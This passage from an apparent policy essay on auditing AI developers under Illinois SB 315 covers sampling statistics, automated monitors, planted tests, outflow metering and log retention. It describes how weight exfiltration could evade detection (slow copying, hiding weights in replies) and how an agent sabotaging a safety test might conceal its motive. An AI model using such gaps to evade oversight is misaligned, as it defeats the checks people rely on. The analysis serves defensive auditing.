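OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published account except the general scope and terms of the work. In return, the investigators attached a statement saying that, apart from cases noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Under SB 315, the developer describes and justifies its own redactions. Illinois could easily improve on that by requiring the auditor to say whether the redactions removed anything important to the audit's conclusions.

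### How many records must an auditor read?

Suppose 1% of a developer's records contain evidence of an incident, and an auditor reads *n* of them at random. The chance of missing every bad record is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must be no more than 5%, so

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

The auditor therefore needs to read 299 records, and the answer is almost the same whether the company has 100,000 records or 100 million.

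Random sampling becomes much less efficient when bad records are rare. If only one of a million records is bad, a random sample of *n* records has an *n* in a million chance of including it, so the auditor must read 950,000 records for a 95% chance of finding it.

| Bad records in 1 million | Records to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 300 |
| 1,000 | About 3,000 |
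| 100 | About 29,500 |
| 10 | About 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

In Anthropic's review, six of 141,006 runs contained the three intrusions. An auditor reading runs at random would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six, and about 137,000 for the same chance of finding all three intrusions.

The table also assumes that the auditor recognises every bad record. An auditor who recognised only 70% of them would need to read 427 records instead of 299 in the first example. In the one-in-a-million case, reading every record would give only a 70% chance of finding the bad one.

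If an auditor samples 299 records and finds nothing wrong, that is good evidence that fewer than 1% are bad. But in a set of 10 million records, almost 100,000 could still be bad. An auditor's report should therefore state how common a problem must be for the audit to have a good chance of finding it. SB 315 requires a description of the audit's methods, but not this figure.

Automated monitors are a better way to look for rare events than random sampling. Suppose one of 1 million records is bad, and a monitor reads them all, catching 90% of bad records and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. Staff then have about 1,000 flagged records to read, rather than 950,000 chosen at random, and there is a 90% chance that the bad record is among those flagged. But the auditor has to know that the monitor catches 90% of bad records. The developer's past incidents can't establish this, because the ones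 the monitor missed may never have been discovered.

### Measuring what staff miss

Auditors can get that number from planted tests. An auditor might copy a file of random numbers, as large as the model's weights, from a secure server to an outside address. To test reviewers, the auditor might tell an AI agent to write a safety test that no model can fail. Poisoned documents need more care because a real model could learn from them, so the auditor should put them only into a copy of the dataset and check whether the developer's filters remove them.

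As with simulated break-ins, 20 tests give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If staff notice 12 of them, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 81%. Staff would have only a 2.5% chance of noticing 12 or more if the true rate were 36%, and the same chance of noticing 12 or fewer if it were 81%. With 60 noticed out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 70%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95%, staff would have to notice 59 tests without missing any.

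Even a rough detection rate makes a developer's reports easier to interpret. If a company finds three real incidents in a year and notices 60% of planted ones, a reasonable estimate is that it had 3/0.6 = 5 incidents. The same calculation with the ends of the interval for the detection rate gives a range of about four to eight. That range does not allow for chance in the number of real incidents.

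The detection rate also helps in estimating the chance that a company missed a theft when it finds nothing. In the earlier example of a developer with a 5% yearly chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of an undetected theft after a year without an alarm is 2.1% if the detection rate is 60%, 3.3% if it is 36% and 1.0% if it is 81%.

All of this depends on how closely the planted tests resemble real incidents. Suppose auditors plant 20 thefts, 10 clumsy and 10 careful, and staff notice all the clumsy ones but only 2 of the careful ones. The overall detection rate would be 60%, but the rate for careful thefts would be only 20%, so auditors should report the results for each level of difficulty separately. Sabotage is especially hard to imitate, because an agent instructed to spoil a test may say so in its written reasoning, while an agent with its own motive might not.

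A company that designs its own planted tests can make them easy or tell its security team when to expect them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, addresses both problems. Authorities select the financial firms that must undergo "threat-led penetration testing", normally at least every three years. Testers study who might attack the firm, then imitate those attackers on its live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the test, so the security team has to respond as it would to a real attack. That small group can stop the test if it might cause damage.

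If each such test counts as one result, a single bank would need 60 years to accumulate 20 results. The tests are good for finding serious weaknesses but much less useful for estimating a detection rate. An AI law could combine one long test every few years with frequent small ones, such as a fake transfer each month. SB 315 requires neither, but if a developer promised planted tests in its framework, the auditor would have to check that it had carried them out.

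### Why weights can't be counted like plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have another way to look for thefts that nobody has noticed. They add what a plant received to its opening stock, subtract what it shipped, and compare the result with what is there now. The difference is the "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A positive difference can mean a loss, but because of measurement errors, the figure is rarely exactly zero even when nobody has taken anything. Suppose the combined error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 kg. To limit false alarms to 5%, inspectors set the alarm at 1.645 × 2 ≈ 3.3 kg. A loss then has to be about 6.6 kg, another 3.3 kg above the alarm level, to have a 95% chance of setting it off.

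| Amount stolen | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 kg | 5% (false alarms) |
| 1 kg | 13% |
| 3.3 kg | 50% |
| 6.6 kg | 95% |

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kg of plutonium as the approximate amount from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. In this example, the inspectors would probably notice if that much were stolen at once. The great advantage of the method is that a shortage shows up in the accounts even if the plant never noticed the theft, provided that nobody has falsified the measurements.

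Copying weights leaves nothing missing, so the closest equivalent to checking for a shortage is to compare how much data leaves the server with how much should have left. Suppose a service normally sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, and the developer can predict each day's total with a standard deviation of 1%, or 10 gigabytes. A thief copies a 1-terabyte model over 100 days, at 10 gigabytes a day. If the alarm is set to go off on 5% of days without theft, it has only a 26% chance of going off on each day of the theft.

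Adding up the days can expose the theft. If the daily errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the standard deviation over 100 days is 10 × √100 = 100 gigabytes. The missing 1,000 gigabytes is ten times that, so the developer would almost certainly notice. But if the same error recurs every day, for example because a meter always reads 1% low, the standard deviation over 100 days is 1,000 gigabytes, and the chance of an alarm is still only 26%. An auditor should therefore check the meters as well as the totals.

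Measuring outflow has gaps that material accounting doesn't. It won't catch someone who carries out a portable drive, and a thief who hides pieces of the weights in ordinary replies may not change the total volume. Catching that thief requires something like Rinberg and colleagues' method, which checks the content of the replies. There is also no obvious equivalent for detecting poisoning or sabotage, because neither requires moving a large amount of data out of the building.

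### How long must the records survive?

An annual search can cover only the records that still exist. If a developer deletes its logs after 90 days, an auditor who arrives once a year can examine only the last 90 of 365 days. If thefts are equally likely on any day, the logs for about three-quarters of them will be gone by then. Keeping logs for 14 months would cover the whole year and give the auditor two months to finish.

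Searches prompted by unexpected news need logs to be kept longer. Two years of logs would have covered Linwei Ding's first copying at Google and the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, though not every BRICKSTORM intrusion. Section 10 of SB 315 requires developers to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward, but it sets no minimum retention period for the logs an auditor would need.

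Keeping records longer also gives later auditors another chance. Suppose each annual search has a 50% chance of recognising a particular theft. If the logs survive for three searches and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one search succeeds is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

In reality, auditors who use the same methods will often miss the same things, so the improvement would be smaller. But later auditors may have better tools or know about an attack discovered since the first audit.

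Storing access logs costs too little to justify deleting them. If a developer records 10 million entries a day at 500 bytes each, two years of logs take up 3.65 terabytes, which costs about $73 a month to store at $20 per terabyte. Full copies of network traffic would cost much more, and keeping customers' conversations for years would threaten their privacy. Developers could start with access logs and the transcripts of their own agents and tests, which usually involve no customers. They should keep these records in the kind of add-only store that RAND described.

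### The risks of letting auditors in

Each person with access to a developer's secrets is someone a thief could bribe or hack. If an audit team has ten members, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of leaking the weights, the team adds about 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of theft. That would be a substantial increase for a developer whose risk was 5% before the audit.

Most of this risk is avoidable. An auditor looking for weight theft needs the access and traffic logs but not the weights. An auditor looking for a backdoor must work with the model, but can do so on the developer's own computers. Planted tests need very little access to secrets, since the auditor can use a file of random numbers.

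SB 315 lets developers bar auditors from copying or removing material, require them to work on the premises, and restrict their note-taking. Latham & Watkins suggests that developers adapt the procedures they already use when outsiders test their security. A ban on copying probably does little harm to the audit, but tight limits on notes could do serious harm. An auditor who samples 299 records has to write down which ones they were and what they contained, or nobody else can check the work. The auditor could leave the notes in locked storage at the developer's offices, where the state could inspect them.

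Some findings are also dangerous to publish. A report that a company's staff missed 8 of 10 careful thefts would help thieves, at least until the company fixed the problem. But if the company may redact every embarrassing result, the public can't tell a good audit from a bad one. A sensible compromise is to send the full results to the regulator at once and publish the detection rate a year later. Auditors, like the companies they inspect, can't always distinguish concealment from ignorance, so the regulator would also need to see the evidence behind the auditors' conclusions.
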